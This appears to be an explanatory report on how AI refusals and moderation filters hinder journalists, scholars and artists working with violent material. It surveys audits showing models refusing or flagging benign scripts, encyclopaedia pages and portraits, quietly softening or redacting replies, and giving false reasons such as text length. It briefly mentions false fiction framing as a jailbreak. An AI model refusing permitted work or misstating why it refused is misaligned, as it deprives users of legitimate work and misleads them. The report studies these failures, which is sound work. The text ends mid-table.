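# How AI refusals affect journalists, researchers and artists who work with violent and extremist material

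## How refusals arise and whom they affect

A refusal occurs when an AI system declines to do what a user asked. It may take the form of a polite sentence, a blocked prompt, an output that vanishes or an error message. Companies that offer language models and image generators build in refusals to keep their systems from helping people do harm. The same safeguards also stop requests that would have caused no serious harm, which researchers call over-refusal. Refusals particularly affect journalists, scholars of violence and extremism, novelists, comedians and visual artists because they work with dark material, meaning documentary or invented text, images or recordings about violence, extremism, atrocity or destruction. Refusal friction is what they lose in time, quality, money and choice of subject because of refusals and the fear of them.

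A reporter with only an hour to get through a long report on a war may ask an AI to summarise it. A useful summary keeps the casualty figures, the weapons and the report's account of who did what. Sometimes the AI refuses to give any summary. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise two publications on AI in the Gaza war, which it declined to do.

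A scholar studying interviews with survivors of a mass shooting might want a model to code them, which means labeling passages by theme, such as guilt or anger at the police, so that a research team can compare them. The model has to code every transcript by the same criteria. If it refuses to code the most graphic passages, the survivors' accounts of the worst moments will be missing from the data, and the theme counts will be skewed.

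A novelist writing a massacre scene needs sustained prose that depicts injury and terror, perhaps from the killer's point of view. The scene has to convince readers, but it does not have to be usable as a plan for a real attack.

### Where the system can stop a request

The earliest safeguard is trained into the model itself. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on example requests paired with good answers, which for harmful requests are refusals. People or other models then rank alternative answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) describes safety training as having moved from keyword filtering to such methods. A trained refusal appears to the user as ordinary prose, in the same window as any other reply.

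A business that deploys a model can add restrictions in a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. A novelist may therefore get a massacre scene from one product but be refused by another that runs on the same model.

Many services also run a moderation filter, a separate classifier or word list that checks the model's input or output and can block it. A word list matches strings, while a classifier scores the text for each category of content, and someone has to choose the score at which to act. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers such a filter to other businesses and advises them to treat its scores as signals rather than automatic decisions to block, though they can ignore this advice. A user whose input fails the check usually sees a notice or an error instead of an answer. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social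 Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) sent thousands of Wikipedia pages to several systems. For some pages, OpenAI's GPT-5 returned a message about "limited access to this content for safety reasons", and for some the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek returned the words "Content Exists Risk".

Filters can also interrupt a reply that the model has already begun to write. *Handle streaming refusals*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, distinguishes three kinds of refusal: an error code when input fails a check, ordinary text when the model itself declines, and a stop signal when a classifier interrupts a reply in progress. A novelist could therefore see a scene break off mid-paragraph. Anthropic tells programmers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the stop, or to clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals continue.

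A companion guide, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, explains that the request may then pass to another Claude model, which in some categories is less capable. The stop signal can name a policy area, but it can also come without a category or an explanation. Violence and extremism have no category of their own, so they presumably fall under "general_harms", a catch-all category that benign work can also trigger. Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026 "general_harms" was not one of them, which suggests, but does not show, that false positives are more common there.

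Image services use several layers of checks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model screens the request before generation begins, a monitoring model checks the text and any uploaded pictures, and the same monitor inspects the finished image before the user sees it. Any of these checks can prevent an illustrator from getting the picture.

Providers can also act against users' accounts. OpenAI says one use of its filter is to intervene with accounts that submit flagged content, and the OpenAI image card describes suspensions over ongoing patterns of misuse, though that passage concerns biological risks. A scholar who uploads extremist posts all day could reasonably worry that the work will look like a pattern of misuse, and counts of refused prompts don't measure that worry.

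People who run an open-weight model avoid most of this. The developer has published the model's files, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. The only refusals that remain are those trained into the model.

### Why a model's own explanation is a poor guide

Users generally prefer a refusal that comes with a reason, but the reason may be wrong. If a separate filter stopped the request, the model that the user then questions played no part in the decision. If the model refused because of its training, its explanation may still be wrong. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a chat model without visible reasoning must decide to refuse before its first word. Its explanation therefore comes after the decision.

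Dai and colleagues found that some of the reasons models gave for refusing were not credible. They asked models to repeat Wikipedia pages, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cited the text's length in 69.8% of its refusals. It gave this reason for refusing to repeat a long page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, although the researchers counted more than 380 instances in which it had repeated longer pages.

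A model's decision to refuse does not always match its reasoning. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) collected requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed for a justified exception. Models refused 75.4% of them. In 57.5% of cases, the reply engaged with what was wrong with the rule, but the model still declined to help.

Models are somewhat better at forecasting their refusals than at explaining them. Gondil asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then put the same requests to them in fresh conversations. The forecasts were right 80 to 96% of the time overall, but only 56 to 79% of the time for requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Weapons questions were among the hardest to forecast. Gondil suggests this is because legitimate uses, such as history and chemistry, overlap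 with harmful ones. Reporters and war historians who ask a model in advance what it will accept therefore get some of its least reliable forecasts.

### Errors, rules and softened answers

When a writer complains that a model refused a request, the safeguard may have blocked something the provider meant to allow. Better filters or better training would fix that error.

In other cases the system applies a rule correctly, but the user dislikes the rule. The OpenAI image card lists religious satire among the categories that its safeguards should protect against. A cartoonist whose satirical drawing of a religious figure is refused under this rule has no bug to report, and only a change of policy would help. Such changes do happen. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a 2025 post from OpenAI's model-behaviour side, announced a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards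 preventing real-world harm. Users can't tell whether a refusal is a mistake or the intended result of a rule unless the company has published a rule precise enough to check against.

Sometimes a model answers, but the answer is softened or incomplete. Dai and colleagues found replies in which the model replaced or redacted parts of a text it should have repeated word for word. Providers can also weaken answers deliberately. In June 2026 the software developer Simon Willison reported on the outcry over Anthropic's policy of limiting, without telling users, the effectiveness of some replies about building advanced AI. Anthropic apologised and made the intervention visible. The policy did not concern violent material, but the same method would work on any subject.

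For the scholar with the interviews, a softened answer is probably worse than a refusal, since an error message at least leaves a visible gap in the data. Softening also makes refusal rates harder to interpret. Dai and colleagues' audit found refusal rates of 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for its successor GPT-5 (both since superseded). But they excluded non-explicit refusals, which they describe as increasingly common in newer models, so some of the apparent improvement may be a shift from explicit refusals to non-explicit ones.

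### The forms a refusal takes

The most detailed description of those forms comes from linguistics. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on pragmatics, the study of how people use language to act on one another, and treats a refusal as a threat to the asker's self-image that a speaker can soften or sharpen. The researchers gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and coded each of the 3,200 replies by what it actually did, because models sometimes state a refusal and then comply, or the reverse.

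| What Li and colleagues coded | Result |
|---|---|
| Action, all replies | 77% did not comply, 17% complied fully, 4% complied partly, 2% met a filter's error |
| Reason, non-compliant replies | 70% ethics, 23% none, 6% the provider's policy, 1% lack of ability |
| Directness, non-compliant replies | 90% explicit, 10% implicit |
| Alternatives, non-compliant replies | 55% offered other help, 39% supplied some |

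Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0 to 4%. Models now typically refuse by making a moral judgement about the request and suggesting an alternative. When one prompt asked where to stab a person in order to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and recommended that anyone with thoughts of harming others see a mental health professional. A crime writer who asked the same question without mentioning the novel might well get the same advice. All 200 prompts in the study were harmful, so it shows how models refuse but does not measure how often they over-refuse.

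### Depiction, analysis and operational help

Reporters, scholars and novelists who work with violent material mostly want help depicting or analysing it. Depicting violence means showing or narrating it, while analysing it means explaining its causes, patterns or effects. Operational help is information someone could use to carry out an attack. The usual measure of operational help is uplift, which is how much a response helps someone do harm beyond what ordinary public sources would.

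OpenAI's filter roughly separates depiction from instruction. Its "violence" category covers content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, while "illicit" covers advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts. A high violence score therefore does not by itself indicate danger. In OpenAI's own example, a single frame from a war film scores above 0.8. Even a refusal can trigger the filter if it discusses the harmful subject.

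Problems arise when a business blocks text because of its score for depicting violence. In Dai and colleagues' audit, violence accounted for 81.5% of the Wikipedia content that OpenAI's filter flagged, including a biographical account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. The flag is correct under the category's wording, but it would be an absurd reason to withhold the page.

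Trained refusals can also depend on surface wording. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four small open-weight models on 256 safety examples mixed with ordinary instructions, varying only the wording of the sample refusals. In one version, each refusal began with a stock apology and then gave reasons. In another, it gave only the reasons. After training with the apology, a Llama model declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. It answered 39% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in one standard test, compared with 71% after training on reasons alone. Its compliance with harmful requests was 6% or lower in both cases. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock apology leads a model to rely on surface wording. The size of the effect may differ in commercial models, which are far larger.

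Making a model more or less cautious does not by itself remove the problem. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) found that strengthening any of the internal signals tied to refusal in three open-weight models also made them refuse harmless prompts more often.

Graphic detail is as misleading a sign of danger as vocabulary. A page on what a bullet did to a survivor's leg is hard to read but of no use to an attacker, while a dry list of quantities and suppliers may help one without containing a violent word.

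Some material is hard even for a careful human reader to classify as harmful or legitimate. A scholar might study a bomb-making manual from a suspect's flat, but someone else could follow its instructions. A recruiter's speech convincing enough for a novel might also recruit people. Who users say they are and why they say they are asking do not settle such cases, because the system cannot check these claims. A false claim to be writing a novel, for example, can serve as a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model give help that its developer meant it to refuse. Some providers respond with verified access, in which they check a user's identity or employer and then loosen some restrictions.

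### What each kind of evidence can show

There is good direct evidence on how refusals hinder fiction writing, less on how they hinder research, and the least on how they hinder journalism. The evidence was also gathered with different methods to answer different questions.

An audit sends many chosen inputs to a closed system and infers its rules from the responses. If auditors repeat their runs, they can show which subjects trigger refusals and whether the pattern changes. In Dai and colleagues' regular rounds, GPT-4.1 did not refuse to repeat the Wikipedia page on anti-abortion movements, but it refused in 75 of 100 further attempts. Audits are less useful for studying working life, because reporters do not typically use chatbots to repeat encyclopaedia pages.

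Some researchers log the refusals that interrupt their own studies. These records cover real tasks and can show how the resulting gaps affected the data, but each covers only one project, often with a model that the provider has since replaced. Testimony from writers, artists and reporters is the best source on fear, self-censorship and abandoned subjects. It cannot be used to estimate how often refusals happen, because people whose requests went through have little reason to write about them.

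Misuse tests measure how much harmful output gets past the safeguards, which could increase if those safeguards were loosened for professionals. OpenAI's system card reports that, with its main new image model, 0.64% of test prompts for violent or gory pictures would have led to the user seeing an image that broke the rules. The card gives no matching figure for legitimate pictures that the same safeguards blocked, so an illustrator cannot tell from it how much acceptable work is lost to keep that rate low.

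## Tests with television scripts, books and art

To measure over-refusal, auditors need material that a safeguard should plainly allow. Several research teams have used works that society already accepts, such as popular television, library novels and museum art. If a safeguard blocks one of these, the auditors don't have to argue about whether the content was too dangerous to exist, because a broadcaster, library or museum has already made it available. The block suggests over-refusal but doesn't prove it, since a provider might have reasons not to produce what a television channel shows late at night on demand for an unknown user.

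### The television audit

The first large test of this kind grew out of the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in which the use of AI in screenwriting was a major dispute. American researchers wanted to know whether ChatGPT could write a good script, but they often couldn't get any script from it, according to Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* (2024). When they gave it a prompt based on a summary of a *Game of Thrones* episode, ChatGPT declined and showed a red warning about its usage policies. The researchers decided to study ChatGPT's moderation instead.

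Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, took all 1,392 first-season episodes of the 100 most-watched shows on IMDb and collected up to three summaries of each, ranging from one sentence to a scene-by-scene account. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from the summaries, and also found 81 real scripts, mostly of pilot episodes. They ran the prompts and scripts through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, the filter that OpenAI offers to other businesses. Because the endpoint did not always return the same result for the same text, they ran each script many times, producing 269,578 outputs.

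The endpoint flagged 69.1% of the real scripts, 18.6% of the scripts written by GPT-3.5 and 17.2% of those written by GPT-4. Many of the flagged shows were not aimed at adults. The endpoint flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG, which means unsuitable only for younger children, and 71% of those rated TV-14. OpenAI's minimum age for users was 13.

Violence was the most common reason that both real and generated scripts were flagged. *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow* had the highest rates for generated scripts, each with more than 45% flagged. After accounting for age rating and the other genres, Mahomed and colleagues estimated that horror added about 22 percentage points to the chance of a flag, crime 17 and fantasy 12. The estimate for war was the largest, at 42 points, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

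The gap between real and generated scripts has at least two possible explanations. One is length. A real script averages 11,728 words, while the generated ones averaged 576 in a pilot run, so a real script has far more room for something that sets off the filter. The other is that the models wrote tamer episodes than the researchers requested. When GPT-4 worked from the scene-by-scene summaries, the endpoint flagged the summaries more often than the resulting scripts, and Mahomed and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was not accurately producing the requested episode. If so, a screenwriter would get a script that passes the filter because the model left out the violence.

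### From score to flag to refusal

The endpoint scored each text from 0 to 1 in 11 categories, each with its own threshold. It flagged any text that exceeded the threshold in at least one category. Mahomed and colleagues worked out the thresholds by finding the highest score that passed and the lowest that failed. The thresholds were about 0.62 for violence, 0.53 for sexual content, 0.42 for harassment and 0.01 for instructions on self-harm.

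To compare categories, the researchers divided each score by its category's threshold, so a result above 1 meant a flag. On that scale, the generated *Luke Cage* scripts averaged 0.93 for violence. So many scripts were close to the threshold that a slightly different one would probably have flagged many more or many fewer of them.

A flag was not the same as a refusal. In late 2023 ChatGPT wrote its whole reply first and checked it afterwards, and one of three things then happened:

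- The reply stayed as it was.
- The reply turned orange and a notice appeared, but the user could still read it.
- A red notice appeared and the text vanished.

Flagged prompts still received replies. The endpoint reported only whether a text was flagged, so the audit doesn't show how many of the flagged scripts ChatGPT would have withheld and how many it would only have turned orange. Programmers who used the model directly received the text whether or not it was flagged. Sorelle Friedler, one of the study's senior authors, told Penn Engineering that 69% of the real scripts "wouldn't make it through the content filters". That fairly describes how many were flagged, but ChatGPT would not necessarily have withheld all of them.

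The audit could also undercount refusals. Some of GPT-4's "scripts" were apologies saying it could not fulfil the request. A short apology would often pass the filter, so the audit would count it as an unflagged script.

The audit's exact figures come from a version of the endpoint that OpenAI replaced within weeks of the audit. The new version behaved differently in early tests, and the old one no longer appeared to be available. But in 2025, Dai and colleagues ran Wikipedia pages through the endpoint and found that it still tended to flag violence regardless of context.

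### Whose stories the filters catch

Three of the television researchers later asked whether filters make more mistakes with stories about some groups of people than others. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested five moderation services: OpenAI's endpoint, Google's text moderation, Jigsaw's Perspective, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude instructed to act as a moderator. The test material included online comments and thousands of plot summaries of films and television episodes.

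The researchers again used age ratings to decide what should pass, counting any flag on the summary of a film rated PG-13 or lower, or an episode rated TV-14 or lower, as an error. They then divided the error rate for texts about a group by the error rate for all texts, and called the result speech suppression. A value of 2 means that a service wrongly flags texts about that group twice as often as texts overall. For services that return only scores, they compared median scores in the same way.

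Overall error rates were low on what the researchers called generative AI data, which consisted of the plot summaries and a set of test texts from OpenAI. OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged about 3% of the acceptable texts, Llama Guard 6% and Claude 8%. The rates on comments and tweets were 20%, 20% and 60%, respectively. The summaries may have been easier to classify, since an encyclopaedia's account of a stabbing is milder than the scene itself. Novelists submit scenes, so they may see error rates higher than 3%.

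Texts about non-Christian religions fared worst. After Proebsting and colleagues accounted for length and type of material, these texts were the only group that all five services treated significantly worse than other text. On the generative AI data, Llama Guard wrongly flagged them at 2.35 times its usual rate, and Google's median score for them was 3.58 times its usual level. The services tended to flag them as hateful. Texts about disability were more likely than others to be flagged for self-harm, and texts about gay or straight people for sexual content.

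On the same data, OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged texts about men at five times its usual rate, and Claude wrongly flagged about a quarter of them, so the errors did not fall only on marginalised groups. Differences in plot may partly explain this. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that stories tagged with different identities also differ in content, so identity alone can't explain the ratios. In a separate test, which used short stock phrases and changed only the identity word, OpenAI's endpoint made almost no errors on religious terms but flagged terms for sexual orientation far more often than others. The result for religious terms suggests that its errors on non-Christian stories come from the surrounding text and not from the name of the religion.

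Many of the errors on creative text involved violence. The researchers read 50 wrongly flagged or high-scoring texts per service from the generative AI data. They found violence in 32 of the texts for Claude, 30 for Google, 29 for OpenAI's endpoint and 24 for Jigsaw, but only 11 for Llama Guard. Many of Llama Guard's other errors were on harmless descriptions.

The two studies suggest that writers of crime, horror, fantasy and science fiction are the most exposed to filters, and that setting a violent story in a Muslim, Jewish or Hindu community probably adds to the risk. How badly these writers are affected depends on what each product does with flagged text, and neither study measured that across products.

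### Restricted books and the move to warnings

A newer study, *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026), examined model output about controversial books. It used 200 titles that people had formally asked American schools or libraries to remove or restrict, according to American Library Association records for 2000 to 2023, and matched them by era and genre with 200 well-known books that had no such record. The restricted set included *Lolita*, *Beloved* and *The Handmaid's Tale*.

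In February 2026 the researchers asked six models 17 questions about each book and collected 40,800 replies. Some questions were neutral, such as a request for a plot summary. Others were written in a role, such as a parent wondering whether a 14-year-old should read the book. One was a direct request for the most controversial or explicit scenes. A program searched the replies for refusals, warning phrases such as "mature content" and hedges such as "it depends on".

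The models refused 30 times, or in 0.07% of cases. Of these refusals, 27 concerned restricted books, but no book consistently led to refusals. Warnings were common for both sets of books, and more common for the restricted ones.

| Model | Refusals in 6,800 replies | Replies with warnings, restricted books | Replies with warnings, other books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 37.7% | 29.3% |
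| GPT-4o | 1 | 46.3% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 47.9% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 41.5% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-Plus | 7 | 42.0% | 32.6% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 1 | 51.9% | 39.1% |

Models also hedged more often for restricted books, by about 3 percentage points on average. Yu and colleagues conclude that models now handle sensitive but legal material by adding cautions instead of refusing, a shift the study's subtitle describes as "from refusal to warning". The study did not observe that shift, because it collected only one round of replies. The oldest model tested, GPT-4o from 2024, refused just once, so any shift may have happened well before 2026.

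The program may have counted some neutral descriptions as warnings. The largest gap between the two sets of books, 19 percentage points, came from a request for a neutral library catalogue note on why a book had been challenged. For many of these books, an accurate note would contain the word "explicit", which the program counted as cautionary language. Human checkers agreed with the program's labels on 94% of a sample, but that doesn't show whether the definition of cautionary language was too broad.

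The warnings could still matter to authors, because a chatbot may tell prospective readers that a challenged novel contains sexual content when it doesn't. The models mentioned sexual content in 87.5% of replies about restricted books, although the researchers estimate that only 60 to 70% of those books contain any.

Violence showed the opposite pattern. The models mentioned it in 86% of replies about unrestricted books and 76% of replies about restricted ones, largely because classics such as *War and Peace* contain so much of it. Yu and colleagues infer that the models don't follow a blanket rule of treating violence with caution. This is plausible, but the study was not designed to test it. The books in its restricted set were challenged mainly over sex, LGBTQ+ themes, race, politics and religion, so it never compared books challenged for violence with others.

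The book study only partly updates the 2024 picture. It shows that a critic, teacher or reporter who asks a model about a disturbing novel will almost always get an answer. But the researchers didn't ask the models to write, continue or edit a disturbing scene, and they didn't run any prose through a moderation filter. They also used the models through APIs rather than consumer apps. The 69% in the television audit and the 0.07% here therefore don't show a decline over time, and both could be true of the same company's products at once. The first figure measures how often a filter flagged the text of violent drama, and the second measures how often models declined to talk about books.

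### Portraits, nudes and Nazi officials

Image generators have had stricter rules than chatbots. In the best-known audit of them, *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) wrote 161 prompts on subjects that carry social stigma. Most of the prompts asked for a realistic portrait or representation of a person. They tried each prompt on three systems from Stability AI, on Midjourney, and on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 as Microsoft offered it in Bing Image Creator. The five systems censored 24.17% of the 805 attempts. Every prompt returned thousands of pictures on Google's image search.

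The audit's most quoted figure is that 83% of prompts for artistic nudity were moderated. It comes from a set of 30 prompts given to DALL-E 3 in Microsoft's product and can't be applied to DALL-E 3 inside ChatGPT, where the checks may have been different. Besides refusals, in which the product blocked the prompt or withheld pictures, Riccio and colleagues counted it as moderation when the product blurred images, asked for a more specific prompt or returned fewer than the usual four pictures.

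All five systems blocked every prompt that contained "nude" or a word derived from it, including one describing museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. But Midjourney and the Stability AI systems sometimes produced nudity when a prompt asked for a new version of a famous nude, such as Botticelli's *Birth of Venus* or Michelangelo's *David*, without using the word. Riccio and colleagues conclude that the prompt checks probably relied on keywords.

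The results on violent subjects were less consistent. All five providers' rules prohibited violent content, but none of the systems blocked a portrait of an assassin or a mafia boss. Microsoft's product blocked portraits of a sniper and a drug dealer. It also refused prompts for "a nazi official", "a red army official" and "a fascist president", and it generated pictures of a Franco regime official but withheld them. It did produce a picture of a communist dictator. The other four products blocked none of the political prompts, so an illustrator working on a history of the 1930s and 1940s would have had trouble with Microsoft's product but little or none with the others.

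These were portraits, so the audit provides no evidence about images of battles, corpses or ruined cities. The researchers also didn't repeat their prompts to see how much the results varied, even though image platforms block prompts inconsistently. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, sent political prompts to three platforms every week for three months and found that almost no prompts were blocked every time.

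### War, atrocity and horror in pictures

The closest thing to an audit of war imagery is *Generic visuality of war?* (Makhortykh and Bareikytė, 2025), which compares the American generator Midjourney with Kandinsky, a model from the mostly state-owned Russian bank Sber. The researchers asked both for professional photographs of 41 Ukrainian cities, describing each city as under attack, occupied or liberated by either Russia or NATO. Midjourney produced images for every prompt, even those about events that never happened, such as a NATO attack on Kyiv. Kandinsky blocked 49% of the prompts, including every request to show a Russian attack. The researchers had already dropped prompts that named Ukraine as the party responsible, because Kandinsky blocked any prompt containing the word "Ukraine".

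Kandinsky's blocks look more like political censorship than caution about violence, because it produced some pictures of attacks by NATO. Midjourney refused no prompts, but its pictures showed ruins, shelling and military machines with few people. Neither system showed much of the dead or wounded. Midjourney would also have given a magazine illustrator some false pictures. When a prompt mentioned the occupation of Mariupol or another city that Russia had destroyed and occupied, it drew handsome, intact streets with Orthodox churches.

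Safety measures may not be the cause. The prompts asked for cities, not casualties, and a model trained on attractive photographs may produce attractive pictures of anything. Makhortykh and Bareikytė collected the pictures in March 2024 and describe them as a historical record, so the pictures don't show what current generators produce.

Most of the more recent work on violent images measures how much generators let through rather than how much they refuse. Its definitions make artists' interests easy to overlook. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a set of prompts for testing the safety of image generators, classifies pictures of tanks, bombs, corpses, visible blood and "fear-inducing monsters" as risky. A generator that refused to illustrate a war memoir or a horror novel would get a better safety score on such a test.

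Many image generators appear to refuse very little. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested five open models, some of which users had altered to remove restrictions, on prompts for violent and other unsafe pictures adapted from ordinary news captions. Human judges found harmful content in 89.2% of the images from the gore prompts. An artist with the right hardware can evidently use such models to depict blood and injury, though the study doesn't report how good the pictures were.

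Commercial systems vary more. *AnimalFarm* (2026) tested models with requests for hateful pictures of human-like animals, and they produced an image for 92.1% of 14,250 queries. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 was the strictest, but it still produced an image for 66.6% of text-only requests, and all of those images were hateful. It clearly doesn't refuse everything dark, but these results don't show that it treats legitimate work well, because a filter can miss hateful cartoons and still block a painting of a massacre.

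No published audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to test current image or video generators on war, historical atrocity or horror using works that the public already accepts. Mahomed and colleagues used television this way, but nobody seems to have used Goya's etchings of war or the storyboards of a horror film. *OVERT* (2025), a test of over-refusal in image generators, has a category for violence, but a language model wrote the prompts from templates.

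Historians and memorial projects have particular reason to want such a test. *Shall androids dream of genocides?* (2023), a research agenda on AI and the memory of mass atrocities, warned that human rights groups might find evidence of war crimes censored from training data and therefore missing from the systems' output. The closest recent study, *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026), tested text. It put 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine to three chatbots in three languages. Safeguards blocked some of Google Bard's answers, but errors were the bigger problem. Even the best combinations of chatbot and language agreed fully with the historians' account only about half the time. The answers date from September 2023, and all three chatbots have changed greatly since.

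Users have complained about AI video tools, but there has been no audit. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) collects comments from users of OpenAI's Sora, who objected to unexplained blocks, shifting rules and the lack of any appeal. One wrote, "AI allowed this yesterday but not today." A few months earlier, the journalist Xhabir Derala described a similar reversal with still pictures in *When the filter becomes the censor* (2025), reporting that ChatGPT produced an illustration of futuristic warfare and then changed what it would allow within hours.

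## Tests with news, political and social subjects

Reporters cover much of the same violence as dramatists, but they work with documentary material, such as court records, casualty reports and accusations against named people. No published audit appears to have followed reporters through real assignments. The closest evidence comes from audits that test AI systems on subjects reporters cover, including wars, abortion law and foreign leaders. These audits show which subjects trigger refusals and how consistent those refusals are, but not how often reporters encounter them in their work.

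### Asking models to repeat an encyclopaedia

The broadest of these audits is AI Watchman, a monitoring system that Dai and colleagues built to test the same AI systems repeatedly on the same material. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web, and matched the 421 topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages. In the summer of 2025, AI Watchman began sending each page to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek roughly every two weeks, with the words "repeat after me". It also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint every week.

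The systems refused or flagged different material. DeepSeek refused 30.9% of the pages on the Chinese topics, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5. Sometimes it replaced the text instead of refusing. When asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it produced one calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". OpenAI's endpoint flagged a text on human rights violations in Turkmenistan, and it flagged an account of the sexual misconduct allegations against Sean Combs as violent.

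GPT-5's stated reasons are the most relevant to reporting, because newsrooms work with allegations and unverified claims every day. It declined to repeat the page on the "Weinstein effect", which names people accused of sexual harassment or assault, because the allegations could be defamatory. It declined the page on the term "tech bro" because it could not verify recent claims about real people. But it also offered a neutral overview of the Weinstein page and help with checking specific claims. Reporters want summaries more often than word-for-word copies, so many would have lost little. Someone who needs the exact wording, for example when cleaning up an interview transcript, would lose more.

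### Refusals that cite length

In its first run, GPT-4.1 gave the text's length as a reason for 103 of its 166 refusals. Treating every refusal as a sign of a sensitive subject would therefore partly measure the length of Wikipedia's pages. But excluding those 103 could leave out refusals that the subject caused, because GPT-4.1 had repeated many longer pages and its explanation might be false.

From mid-August 2025, when GPT-4.1 refused a page citing its length, Dai and colleagues cut the page to its first 19,000 characters, about the median length, and tried again. Some of the shortened requests succeeded. GPT-4.1 refused others a second time, still citing length, and the researchers kept those refusals in the count.

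Page length also complicates the ranking of subjects. GPT-4.1 refused pages on American political figures most often, led by Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Caution about politicians could explain this, but so could length, since Wikipedia's pages on presidents tend to be long. A newsroom testing a product on its own files can guard against this by including some long files on uncontroversial subjects. If a model refuses both a war crimes report and a municipal budget of the same length, the report's subject is probably not the reason.

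### Israel, abortion and the calendar

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such rise. Ceasefire talks over Gaza were in the news, and Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to outside pressure.

The evidence for a change of policy is weak. Each topic had at most ten pages, so the jump amounts to about four extra refusals. The system tried each page only once per round, and the 18 August round covered only 70% of the usual material. The audit also still counted refusals that cited length. Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote the audit, was later more cautious, writing with Engler in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026) that the rate "may have substantially increased".

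The audit has firmer evidence on abortion. In early September 2025, as Texas legislators passed a bill against mailing abortion pills, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion pages rose from zero to 20% (two pages). GPT-4.1's rate reached 30% the following week. The researchers then sent pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It explicitly refused "History of abortion" every time. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and gave non-explicit refusals the other 12 times. It never refused a control page, "Skilled worker".

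These repeats show that the refusals were not due to chance, but they can't show how GPT-4.1 would have responded to 100 attempts a month earlier. It accepted the page on anti-abortion movements in the regular rounds and then refused it in most of the repeats, so it may have accepted some other pages earlier only by chance. Dai and colleagues conclude only that refusals on abortion "did likely increase". According to Metaxa and Engler, GPT-5's refusal rate returned to its usual level a week after the rise. A health reporter who was refused in the first week of September might have had no trouble in the second.

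Across all subjects, GPT-4.1 refused 173 pages in some rounds and repeated them in others. GPT-5 did this with 62 pages, and DeepSeek with seven in English. DeepSeek, the most restrictive system on Chinese politics, was therefore also the most predictable.

The moderation endpoint flagged 89 or 90 items in every complete round between June and September 2025. When Dai and colleagues ran the same material through the previous version, it flagged only 12. A business that automatically blocked flagged text would have blocked about seven times as much of this material after switching versions.

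### Criticism of foreign leaders

The largest recent test of political refusals is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board, which Meta funds through an independent trust, makes binding decisions about content on Meta's platforms. In March 2026 it sent seven prompts to ten commercial models from six companies, including Meta, and collected 13,524 replies.

Two of the prompts asked for criticism, one in a protest flyer and the other in a satirical limerick. The targets were leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. Models refused 34% of requests about the places that actively enforce these laws and 14% of requests about the others. The Board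 counted a flyer or poem without any criticism as a refusal, so its figures include some of the softened answers that AI Watchman leaves out.

The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
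| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4) | 16% | 59% |

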